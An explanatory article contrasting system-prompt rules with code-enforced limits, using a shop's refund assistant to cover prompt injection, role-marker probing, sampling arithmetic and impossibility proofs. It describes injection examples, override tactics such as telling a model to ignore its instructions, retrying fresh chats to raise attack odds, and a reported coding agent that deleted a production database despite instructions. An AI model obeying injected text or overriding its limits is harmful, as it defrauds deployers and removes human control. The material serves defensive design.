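# System prompts and configuration files as limits on what an AI system does

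## What do a system prompt and a configuration file each do?

A system prompt is text in ordinary language that a company places before every conversation with a language model to tell it how to behave. A configuration file is a list of named settings that a program's code reads and uses to choose what to do. Both let the people who run a piece of software change its behaviour without rewriting it, and both are short, easy to edit and often kept in the same folder. But the two are processed very differently once saved, so a rule in a system prompt may not hold the way a setting does.

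Suppose an online shop puts a refund assistant on its website. Customers describe what went wrong with an order, and the assistant looks up the order, answers them and can pay money back. The shop is the deployer, meaning the company or person who builds a product on a language model and writes its system prompt. It has one rule it cares about more than any other: the assistant must never refund more than 50 dollars without a manager's approval. In the system prompt the rule is a sentence, "Never refund more than 50 dollars unless a manager has approved the refund." In the configuration file of the shop's payment software it is a setting:

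```
max_refund = 50
```

The sentence in the system prompt states more of the rule because it mentions the manager. The setting in the configuration file is a name and a number, which a reader can't interpret without knowing what the payment software does with it.

### The sentence in the system prompt

A language model is a program containing a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developers adjust by training it on text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. The software around the model draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again to get the next token.

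A conversation reaches the model as one long sequence. The software labels each part with a role: "system" for the deployer's instructions, "user" for the customer's messages, "assistant" for the model's earlier replies and "tool" for results from other software. Developers train models to rank system instructions above user messages, and user messages above text from tools and documents. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. The model learns it the same way it learns everything else, and no separate mechanism compares two instructions and discards the lower-ranked one. A prompt injection takes advantage of this with text in a message, web page or document that the model wrongly treats as an instruction with authority, such as "A manager has already approved this refund" on a customer's uploaded receipt.

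A model produces only text, so it cannot move money. The deployer therefore gives it a list of tools. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request for outside software to act, such as `issue_refund` with an order number and the amount 80. The surrounding program recognises the request, carries it out and adds the result to the sequence. The refund assistant is a small example of an agent, a model that makes tool calls in a loop until it has finished a task.

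Suppose a customer asks for 80 dollars back on a broken lamp. The shop's software puts the rule at the start of the sequence and the customer's message after it, and the model computes its distributions. If its training has gone well, a reply about needing a manager gets far more probability than a tool call for 80 dollars. No code compares 80 with 50; the "50" in the rule affects the result along with every other token in the sequence, including those in the customer's message.

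### The setting in the configuration file

When the payment program starts, it opens the configuration file and passes the text to a parser, a routine that splits text into parts by a fixed grammar. The parser splits the line at the equals sign into the name `max_refund` and the characters 5 and 0. The program converts those characters into a number and stores it in memory as a typed value, here an amount of money, so that it can compare the value with other amounts. The conversion also catches some mistakes early. It would fail on the word "fifty", and a well-written program would then stop and report the error. Once the program has stored the value, it doesn't use the text of the file again.

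The stored value still does nothing until some line of code uses it. In the shop's software that happens in the function that carries out refunds:

```
def issue_refund(order, amount):
    if amount > max_refund and not manager_approved(order, amount):
        return "refused: needs a manager's approval"
    pay(order, amount)
```

The line that begins with `if` is a branch, where the program takes one of two paths depending on a condition. For a refund of 80 dollars without approval, the condition is true, so the function returns a refusal and never reaches the line that pays. For a refund of exactly 50 dollars, the condition is false and the payment goes through. The approval comes from a record that only managers can write to. The function receives an order and an amount but not the conversation, so a customer who claims to be the manager, however convincingly, cannot affect the comparison.

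Anyone who can read the four lines can confirm that, for every order *o* and every amount *a*, the function pays only if *a* ≤ 50 or a manager has approved the refund of *a* on *o*. This holds even for conversations that nobody has tried, because the outcome does not depend on the conversation. From here on, a guarantee means a statement about behaviour that holds for every input, given assumptions that people can state and check.

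This guarantee comes from the branch, and the file only supplies a number to it. If the deployer pastes `max_refund = 50` into the system prompt, the line becomes a few more tokens, which the model may well treat as a limit. If a programmer deletes the branch, the unchanged line in the configuration file limits nothing. The guarantee also depends on the program reading the key, the value being the one the shop wanted, and every refund going through the branch, and each of these conditions sometimes fails in practice.

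### How settings go wrong

A program can ignore a setting without anyone noticing. Zhang, Piskac and colleagues, in *Static Detection of Silent Misconfigurations with Deep Interaction Analysis*, describe cases where a parameter that users set in the file has no effect on the program. They call these silent misconfigurations because an error message rarely follows. If someone at the shop had typed `max_refunds` with an extra letter, the parser would have stored 50 under a name that no code looks up. The branch would then have used the programmer's default, which might be 500 dollars or no limit.

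Wrong values are a larger and better documented problem. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 real misconfigurations, 309 from a commercial storage system with thousands of customers and 237 from the open-source systems CentOS, MySQL, Apache HTTP Server and OpenLDAP. Mistakes in setting parameters accounted for 70.0 to 85.5 percent of them. Of those parameter mistakes, 38.1 to 53.7 percent were illegal values that clearly broke a format or rule, and an automatic checker could have caught them. Around half of the parameter mistakes, or somewhat more, were therefore wrong values that the format allowed. Inconsistencies between settings that depend on each other caused 12.2 to 29.7 percent of the parameter mistakes. In the refund example, a limit of 5000 is correct while a second setting makes the software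 count in cents, but it permits refunds of 5,000 dollars if someone changes that setting to dollars. Between 21.7 and 57.3 percent of the misconfigurations involved configuration outside the system under study, some of it on entirely different machines.

A valid value can also do serious damage by itself. *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration* (2020) describes an engineer who replaced a fixed policy of always tracing requests (recording their path through the system) with an adjustable tracing rate, initially set to 0.0. He changed the rate to 1.0 to restore the old behaviour. That value would pass any format check, but the change caused a service outage.

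Xu and Zhou (2015), in *Systems Approaches to Tackling Configuration Errors*, list configuration errors among the dominant causes of system failures. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) reports that they made up 27 percent of technical support cases at a major American storage company, and that a misconfiguration at Microsoft left western European customers without the Azure cloud service for more than two hours. These studies start from failures and work back to their causes, so they don't estimate how likely any one setting is to be wrong. They do show that a setting's presence in a configuration file is a weak reason for confidence if nobody has tested it.

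A wrong setting fails the same way in every run, unlike a sentence in a system prompt that a model sometimes disregards. If someone types 500 where the shop meant 50, the branch lets through every request for 400 dollars, including some that the sentence might have stopped. But because the error is consistent, one test with an unapproved refund of 51 dollars exposes it, and correcting one line removes it.

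### Every refund must pass through the branch

A correct branch enforces the limit only on the code path that contains it. The shop might have other ways to pay customers back, such as a staff screen, a nightly job that retries failed refunds or a feature that issues store credit. If any of these calls `pay` directly, the limit does not apply there.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this requirement complete mediation, one of its eight design principles for protection mechanisms: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The check has to apply during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation, and the system needs a foolproof way to identify where each request came from. Designers should also be suspicious of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because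 the authority may have changed since. For example, a payment program that stores "approved" for a customer on Monday and reuses it on Friday would miss any change in the customer's authority between those days.

Some of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles also apply to the refund rule. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless there is a reason to permit it. A mistake in such a system tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon complains about, whereas a mistake in a system that permits access by default tends to let things through unnoticed. So if `max_refund` is missing from the shop's file, the program should pay nothing without approval. Requiring the manager's approval is an example of what they call separation of privilege, in which a lock needs two keys held by different people, so deceiving one of them is not enough to open it. They also call for mechanisms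 small enough to inspect line by line, because ordinary use never exercises the improper paths and so never reveals them.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They cautioned that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it requires showing that its designers have anticipated every possible threat. This caution applies directly to the claim about the four lines of code, because a check that is logically impossible to defeat can still give people false confidence in the system around it.

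### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even when every refund passes through the branch in `issue_refund`, there are some rules it cannot enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out the limits of mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. These include firewalls, most of the protection built into operating systems, and this branch.

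Schneider represents a run of a program as a sequence of steps, σ. A rule of the kind a monitor can enforce must have a test *P*(σ) that says of each run, taken by itself, whether it is acceptable, because the monitor sees only the run in front of it. Two further conditions follow from the monitor's position:

- If a finite run τ is unacceptable, then every continuation of τ is unacceptable too: ¬*P*(τ) implies ¬*P*(τσ) for all σ. The monitor cannot see the future, and the program might stop at τ, so it can never let a bad run continue in the hope that later steps will put things right.
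- If a run σ is unacceptable, some finite beginning of it already is: ¬*P*(σ) implies ¬*P*(σ[..*i*]) for some *i*. Otherwise the monitor would never reach a moment at which to step in.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which have the form "this bad thing never happens". Schneider showed that a monitor of this class can enforce only safety properties.

The refund rule is a safety property because a run violates it as soon as the program pays more than 50 dollars without approval, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "Every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund" is not a safety property, because a customer who is still waiting could be paid later. In a similar example from Schneider, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, since the seller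 can simply stop. Rules about information are not safety properties either, for a different reason. Whether the assistant's replies leak something about other customers depends on what it would have replied if those customers' records had been different, and a monitor that sees only one run cannot make that comparison.

The result holds in one direction only, because some safety properties are also unenforceable. One example is "no customer waits more than five days for a refund". This is a safety property because a violation is complete at a definite moment, the end of the fifth day. But a monitor that works by halting the program can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Schneider makes the same point about limits on waiting time in computer systems.

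Schneider also states that for enforcement to work, the monitor must be able to stop the program and must receive every relevant step, and the program must be unable to alter the monitor. An agent with permission to edit the configuration file could raise `max_refund` to 5000, and the branch would then allow the larger refunds. The formal rule must also match the informal one. Schneider notes that there may be many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep", and that whoever writes a rule about sending has to find them all. Similarly, the word "refund" in the shop's rule may or may not cover store credit and free replacements. The branch above also permits two separate refunds of 40 dollars on the same order, so if the shop meant 50 dollars per order, the code needs to keep a running total. Schneider's model allows for this because his monitors can keep a record of earlier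 steps.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that Schneider's limit holds for monitors that can only accept a step or halt the program, but not for monitors that can also suppress or insert steps. In the paper's model, monitors of the second kind can enforce every safety property that a computer can check, except the one that counts everything as a violation. They can also enforce some rules that require something to happen eventually. Code that pays an overdue refund itself, whatever the assistant has or hasn't done, is a rough example. The paper also says that any enforcer should be both sound, meaning that what comes out always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves acceptable behaviour unchanged. A shop that refuses all refunds is sound but not transparent.

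### Hard and soft controls

The sentence and the branch are examples of two kinds of limit. A hard control is a limit that ordinary code outside the model applies, and its result is the same whatever anyone has told the model. A soft control is a limit that depends on a learned model's judgement, so it holds only at some rate. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) makes a similar distinction between deterministic enforcement, which often comes with guarantees, and stochastic enforcement, which has none. Baracaldo uses the name "Pretty Please" enforcement for rules that exist only as a request in a prompt. The paper's opening example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to make no changes. Baracaldo attributes the incident to the use of a prompt in place of access control, an established mechanism that was available.

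The same test applies to several other techniques. Fine-tuning, further training that changes a model's weights and so its default behavior, is a soft control. So is an external classifier, a separate model that judges inputs or outputs and can block them. An output filter, code that checks or restricts a model's text before anyone receives it, is a hard control as long as it works by fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden words. A permission check, such as the branch in `issue_refund`, is code that allows or refuses a tool call before other software carries it out.

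The natural measure of a soft control is its adherence rate, the share of tested cases in which a model's output obeys a given instruction. Even a very high rate is not a guarantee. If the assistant obeyed its refund rule in 99.9 percent of tests and then received 20,000 requests that it should refuse, the shop should expect about 20 improper payments. That estimate assumes that real customers write the way the test cases did, but someone who wants the money will look for wordings that the tests left out.

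Hard controls are not always available, however. Baracaldo sorts policies by how precisely people can define them and how firmly a mechanism can enforce them. One example is preventing sycophancy (a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear), a rule too vague for any deterministic check, so soft enforcement is the best available. The advice is to use a hard mechanism wherever the rule is definite enough to allow one. The refund limit is definite enough, but the shop's wish that the assistant refuse politely is not. Neither the branch nor the setting prevents the assistant from writing that it has refunded 80 dollars when the payment software has just declined the request.

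### An instruction file that looks like configuration

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses both kinds of file, and its documentation explains the difference. A developer can put a file named CLAUDE.md in a project's folder, with instructions such as which tests to run before saving a change. Claude Code loads the file at the start of every session. Like a configuration file, it has a fixed name and location, and teams share it along with their code. But Anthropic states that Claude, the underlying model, treats its contents as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude Code passes the text to the model as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic does not guarantee that the model will follow the instructions strictly, especially if they are vague or conflicting.

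Anthropic recommends keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less reliably, whereas a parser reads a configuration file accurately at any length. If two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily, while a program resolves conflicting settings by the order of precedence in its code. For anything that must not happen, the documentation recommends permission settings and hooks, which the Claude Code program applies regardless of what the model decides.

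An earlier edition of the same page, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, describes what companies that manage many machines should put in the settings and what they should put in CLAUDE.md. Rules that block particular tools, commands or file paths should go in the settings, along with isolation and login requirements. Code style, reminders about handling data and general instructions on behaviour should go in CLAUDE.md. An administrator can also put instructions for the model in the settings file itself, under a key named `claudeMd`. Anthropic's example of such an entry includes "Never push directly to main", an order not to send changes straight to the project's main version. The program parses this key like any other, then passes its value to the model to read.

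## Why does a system prompt only shift probabilities?

When a customer asks the refund assistant for 80 dollars, the shop's software joins the system prompt, messages and tool results into one string. It uses a chat template, a fixed pattern that marks each part's role at its start and end. A tokenizer, which is ordinary code with a fixed vocabulary, then converts the string into a list of token numbers. The shop's rule is now a run of about fifteen numbers near the front of the list, and the customer's message is another run further along.

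Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, point out that a model has only its weights and the string of text it is given to work from. If the software deletes an earlier turn from that string, the model replies as if the turn had never happened.

Customers can write almost anything into this string except the markers. Software that serves a model normally breaks a typed marker into ordinary tokens, so copying the system marker into the chat box produces only punctuation and letters. Ordinary code therefore controls which text receives which marker, and works the same way whatever the customer types. But the marker's effect on the output depends on the model's weights.

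### From tokens to scores

The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier positions to the vector at a given position. The model computes a "query" vector for that position and compares it with a "key" vector at every position up to and including that one. It converts the similarity scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to average a third set of vectors, the "values".

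*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a small example with invented numbers and a context of three tokens, "refund", "order" and "please". In one attention operation, the last position puts 30.9 percent of its weight on "refund", 44.0 percent on "order" and 25.1 percent on itself, so the resulting vector is a blend of all three.

In the refund assistant, the vector at the last position can likewise draw on the "50" in the rule, the "80" in the customer's message and everything in between. The weights in one operation add up to one, so more weight on the customer's message leaves less for the rule. A real model runs many such operations side by side in every layer, so no single weight determines the outcome, but the rule and the customer's message still go into the same averages.

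After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position, *h*, to score every token in its vocabulary. Each token *i* has a learned vector *w*ᵢ and a learned constant *b*ᵢ, and its score is

*z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ

In Hydari and Iqbal's example, *h* is (1.0, 0.5). The token for looking up an order has the vector (2.0, 1.0) and a constant of zero, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same calculation gives 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking for clarification and −1.0 for denying the request.

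The vectors *w*ᵢ and constants *b*ᵢ stay fixed while the model is in use, so a conversation can change the scores only by changing *h*. The shop's rule and the customer's message both affect the scores this way.

These steps are all multiplications, additions and a few fixed mathematical functions, and the model runs the same arithmetic whether or not the system prompt contains a refund limit. If the deployer changes "50" to "500", only the numbers entering the calculation change. Training may have produced weights that behave much like a comparison of 80 with 50, but no programmer wrote that comparison, and nobody can read the weights to confirm that it works in every conversation.

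### From scores to probabilities

A formula called softmax turns the scores into the next-token distribution:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a number the deployer can usually set. At a temperature of 1, the four scores in Hydari and Iqbal's example become probabilities of 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 percent. Denying the request has a negative score but still gets some probability, because the exponential of any number is positive.

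Now suppose that, after the customer's request for 80 dollars, only two next tokens matter. One begins a reply that declines, and the other begins a tool call that pays the money. (A real model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens, but the ratio between any two still depends only on the difference between their scores.) If Δ is the score for declining minus the score for approving, the formula reduces to

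*p*(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ / *T*))

Suppose Δ is 6 after a plain request. At a temperature of 1, exp(6) is about 403, so the chance of approving is about 1 in 404, or 0.25 percent. Another customer tells a sad story about the lamp and claims that the manager agreed by telephone, which lowers Δ to 2. Since exp(2) is about 7.4, the chance of approving rises to about 12 percent. The rule in the system prompt is unchanged, but the customer's message has changed *h* and therefore both scores.

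The system prompt affects the scores in the same way. Suppose that without the rule, the gap after the plain request would have been −1, giving a 73 percent chance of approving. Adding the rule then moved the gap by 7 points, to 6. With the persuasive message in the context, the same rule might move it by only 4. The rule's effect depends on the text around it, unlike a setting such as `max_refund = 50`, which has the same value in every conversation.

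Lowering the temperature might seem to make the assistant stricter. The formula gives these chances of approving the refund:

| Score gap in favour of declining | *T* = 2 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | Highest-scoring token always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.7% | 0.25% | 0.0006% | never approves |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 1.8% | never approves |
| −1 | 62% | 73% | 88% | always approves |

A lower temperature makes improper refunds less likely as long as declining has the higher score. If a message gives the refund the higher score, a lower temperature makes the improper refund more likely, because it favours whichever token scores higher.

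Some software also discards unlikely tokens before drawing one. A method called top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95 percent. At a temperature of 1, the gap of 6 after the plain request gives declining 99.75 percent of the probability by itself, so top-p removes approval. The persuasive request narrows the gap to 2, which gives declining only 88 percent, so approval stays in the set with its full 12 percent.

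Customers can also try again. If each attempt has a 12 percent chance of getting a refund, someone who sends the persuasive message in ten separate chats has about a 72 percent chance of getting at least one. Sampling a single wrong token may be enough, because once the sequence contains the start of a tool call, the most likely next tokens are usually those that complete it. Hydari and Iqbal describe how a small difference in sampled tokens can in this way lead an agent to take a different action.

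### How databases separate commands from data

Programmers dealt with a similar problem in databases. Programs use the language SQL to retrieve records from a database. Suppose the shop's website finds a customer's orders by pasting whatever the customer types in the email box into an SQL command. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of an address could change the command to return everyone's orders. This attack is called SQL injection. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of SQL injection in the 2010s.

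The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the customer's text:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?
```

The program sends the command and the customer's text to the database separately. The database runs the command and uses the text only as a value to look up. If a customer types a fragment of SQL into the email box, the database searches for it as an email address and finds no matching order. This holds for any text a customer could enter, as long as every query on the website works this way.

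In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that sentence. A parameterised query would prevent the equivalent attack on a database, but David C argues that prompts have no such protection, because a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token.

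David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. The refund assistant could become one because it can call `issue_refund` and the customer cannot. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy in conventional software, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of the attack. He recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model, and says a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

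David C says there is "a good chance" that no complete remedy will ever exist, which is a judgement rather than a formal proof of impossibility. His argument is also more about how models are built than about what they can learn. A model that learned in training to treat text strictly according to its role marker would separate instructions from data in practice, even though its design does not. Whether current models have learned to do this is a question for experiments.

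### How role markers affect a model's internal state

Ye and colleagues looked for the effect of role markers in the vectors inside four openly available models. They used a role probe, a simple classifier that takes the vector at one token and estimates which role the model's internal state assigns to that token.

To train the probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and made copies of each passage that differed only in whether the surrounding markers labelled it as system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning or its final answer. Because the words were the same in every copy, the probe could learn only the traces that the markers left in the vectors. In ordinary conversations, users' messages also tend to read like questions and requests, so a probe trained on those could have learned to recognise either the user marker or the style. The researchers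 gave the probe only the vectors for the passage itself, not those for the markers, and added filler text so that it could not use position in the sequence as a clue. They accepted a probe only if it also identified roles correctly in real conversations, which were not part of its training.

They then tested what happens when markers and writing style conflict. For each model, they took 200 conversations with real users' messages and had the model write new replies. They ran each conversation once with the correct markers and once with the whole text inside tool markers, which are supposed to identify outside data. The table gives the average probabilities that the probes assigned to the users' messages.

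| Model | Correct markers: probability of "user" | Tool markers: probability of "user" | Tool markers: probability of "tool" |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Tool markers lowered the probability of "user" by 3 to 12 percentage points. If the markers had determined the role, it would have dropped to nearly zero. The model's own answers scored even higher for their original role, at 85.1 to 97.6 percent under tool markers. In a separate conversation about gardening, passages of gpt-oss-20b's private reasoning scored 85 percent for the reasoning role with correct markers, 83 percent with no markers, and 85 percent with the entire text marked as the user's. Ye and colleagues conclude that style and markers feed into the same internal feature,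 and that style has the stronger effect.

For the system role, a token's position mattered more than the marker. The probe's score for "system" fell steadily the further a token was from the start, and inserting system markers did not raise it. The model would therefore represent the shop's rule as system text largely because the rule is at the front.

The internal scores also correlate with behaviour. In 1,000 trials, a web page contained a planted command with the same wording each time. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b carried out the command in 2 percent of trials in the group with the lowest "user" scores and 70 percent in the group with the highest.

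It is less clear whether the role that a probe measures causes the behaviour. Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), repeated some of the experiments on gpt-oss-20b and got results in the same direction. Mogford then altered the model's internal vectors without changing the text. Pushing them along the probe's direction barely changed the behaviour, but neither did pushing them along a direction chosen to change it, so the test could not have detected a cause. Replacing larger parts of the vectors did change the behaviour, but random changes of the same size had a similar effect. One of the paper's authors replied that the probes measure a downstream sign of the role feature, and that the causal claim rests on the trials that varied only the command's surroundings.

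Ye and colleagues tested models of 20 to 120 billion weights, and larger commercial models may behave differently. Their method also assumes that roles correspond to directions in vector space. Within these limits, the experiments support David C's view. The chat template attaches the right marker to every part of the text, but the marker did not reliably determine how these four models represented that text.

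### Two meanings of "probabilistic"

People who call a language model probabilistic may mean that it selects each token by a random draw, called sampling, so the same request can produce a refusal in one run and a refund in the next. They may also mean that its response to a new message is uncertain. The weights define a function from token sequences to scores, and nobody can work out in advance how that function will treat an untried message, even if the model always gives the same output for the same message.

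*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency, meaning similar results across repeated runs of the same task, separately from robustness, meaning stable performance when the wording or conditions change. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An assistant that obeys the refund rule in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64. It would score 1 if it obeyed the rule in every run, or if it broke the rule in every run. The score for robustness to wording is the success rate on paraphrased instructions divided by the rate on the original ones, with a maximum of 1. The tests covered only natural variation and ordinary faults, so even a high robustness score would not show that an agent resists deliberate attacks.

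Deployers can remove the randomness of sampling. Computers usually draw tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same state. Hydari and Iqbal show that the output is fully determined once the weights, context, decoding procedure, generator state and numerical environment are fixed. A simpler method is greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score. Software usually does this when the deployer sets the temperature to zero.

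In the refund example, greedy decoding amounts to a branch. The assistant declines if Δ is above zero and pays if it is below zero. This looks like the branch in `issue_refund`, but it compares two scores the model computed from the whole conversation instead of comparing 80 with 50.

### Making the output repeatable

In practice, greedy decoding doesn't always give the same output twice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

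The variation comes from rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many people's requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the software splits up long sums. The scores for one customer's message can therefore differ slightly depending on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digits can change which token scores highest when the top two scores are close.

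The effect does not always appear. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports testing one prompt on the smaller model Qwen3-8B, alone and in four larger batches. Only the batch of eight identical prompts produced a different answer, starting at token 58. With a score gap of 6, rounding would not change the refund assistant's decision. With a gap very close to zero, the same message might get a refusal at a quiet hour and an 80-dollar refund at a busy one.

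Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the change increased the time needed to generate 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, based on this work, in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

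Repeatable output is useful to the shop. If the assistant makes an improper refund, an engineer can rerun the same conversation to reproduce the error and check whether a change prevents it. A customer who is refused a refund also can't get a different answer by sending the same message again.

### Why repeatable output has no built-in limit

To turn the refund sentence into a guarantee, the shop would need a lower bound δ > 0 on Δ that holds for every message a customer could send. The chance of approving at that token would then never exceed 1 / (1 + exp(δ / *T*)), and under greedy decoding it would be zero. Neither greedy decoding nor batch invariance provides this bound. Greedy decoding picks the highest-scoring token, whatever the scores are, and batch invariance ensures only that the same input produces the same scores, which is all Thinking Machines Lab claims for it.

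Testing cannot establish the bound either, because there are too many possible messages. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens. Testing one message shows only what the model does with that message, and a small change in wording could change the sign of the gap.

An adherence rate therefore means something different when the output is repeatable, because each test conversation either always succeeds or always fails. Suppose the assistant, running with greedy decoding and batch invariance, obeys the rule in 99.9 percent of test conversations. The other 0.1 percent produce an improper refund every time someone sends them. A customer who finds one can reuse it in a new chat or share it with others, for as long as the model and the rest of its input stay the same.

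The shop can rewrite the system prompt to deal with that conversation, but the new wording also becomes part of the input to every other conversation. It changes *h* in each of them by an amount that nobody can calculate without running the model, so the assistant may now comply with some requests it used to decline. The shop would have to repeat all its tests after each edit.

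## Has it been proved that a prompt cannot give a guarantee?

Testing cannot show that the refund rule holds for every message, but better wording or training might still make it hold. Several papers claim to prove that no wording or training can do this. Two are preprints from June 2026. One argues from the positive probability that softmax gives every token, and the other from the way models process instructions and data together. A 2023 proof deals directly with system prompts. All three rely on assumptions that may not hold for a deployed model, and the two preprints don't show that the failure rate must be large enough to matter. Neither preprint seems to have received a published reply yet.

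### Softmax and repeated attempts

*TRAP* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to use private information without revealing it. For example, an agent that books flights must copy a passport number into a tool call but shouldn't tell the number to whoever is typing. The researchers gave 22 models 500 documents, each with a task that needed a private value and a question that asked for it. Every model that completed more than 60 percent of the tasks withheld the private value less than 27 percent of the time. Adding privacy instructions to the system prompt made models withhold more but complete fewer tasks, and an automatic search for better wording led to the same trade-off.

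Moon and colleagues then offer a theorem to explain why no wording succeeded. It has two premises:

- At every position in the attacker's text, whatever came before, an event that triggers a leak has a probability above some fixed number ε, which is greater than zero.
- If the model completes its task, it has processed the private values, so a triggering event exists at some position.

The paper justifies ε with softmax, because softmax lets instructions and training lower a token's probability but never bring it to zero. Under the theorem, an attack of length *N* produces a leak with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε)^*N*, which approaches one as *N* grows.

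The formula is easier to derive for separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of at least ε, it fails with a probability of at most 1 − ε. These probabilities multiply, so *N* attempts all fail with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*N*, and at least one succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − ε)^*N*. The same calculation gave the 72 percent chance of a refund from ten persuasive messages. Even the plain request, which succeeds 0.25 percent of the time, has about a 92 percent chance of getting at least one improper refund in 1,000 separate chats.

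The attempts don't have to be independent, as long as ε remains a lower bound no matter what happened in earlier attempts. This condition matters in practice because *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that a model's outputs are not always independent.

The theorem is about leaks, but the refund rule has a similar structure. The assistant must be able to write tool calls for small refunds, so it also has every token it needs to write a call for an 80-dollar refund.

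### Gaps in the softmax argument

The probability of success can be positive on every attempt without staying above any fixed ε. Suppose a customer's first message has a 0.1 percent chance of getting an improper refund, and the chance halves with each further message in the same chat because earlier refusals make another refusal more likely. Every message has some chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds never exceeds 0.2 percent, however many the customer sends.

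Moon and colleagues' own tests show that extra attack text can reduce leaks. They compared a plain question with versions that told the model to ignore its instructions, claimed an emergency or asked it to play an unrestricted assistant. Most models leaked less in response to these versions. An attacker can keep the chance of a leak from falling by starting a new chat for each attempt, so the formula suits repeated fresh attempts better than the single long attack in the theorem.

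The premise about completed tasks is also flawed, because taken literally it would mean that a triggering event happens whenever the task succeeds, which would make a leak certain and ε unnecessary. The explanation in the appendix supports only the weaker claim that some attack could trigger a leak, so the argument then depends on softmax.

Every token has a positive probability of being chosen only if the software samples from the full softmax distribution. Top-p sampling gives the tokens it discards a probability of zero, and so does top-k sampling, which keeps only a set number of the most likely tokens. Greedy decoding makes no random draw. Moon and colleagues used greedy decoding wherever a model supported it, so most of the leaks they counted came from the models' highest-ranked answers rather than from unlucky draws.

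None of these decoding methods makes the shop safe, since approval was still possible under top-p sampling after the persuasive message. But they show that an ordinary setting can break the theorem's premise while the assistant can still be persuaded. Moon and colleagues exempt token masking and constrained decoding, in which ordinary code sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero.

### How small a positive probability can be

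Even where the premise holds, the theorem gives no value for ε. A model accepts a limited number of tokens, so it has finitely many possible inputs and there is a smallest positive probability, but that probability could be far too small to matter.

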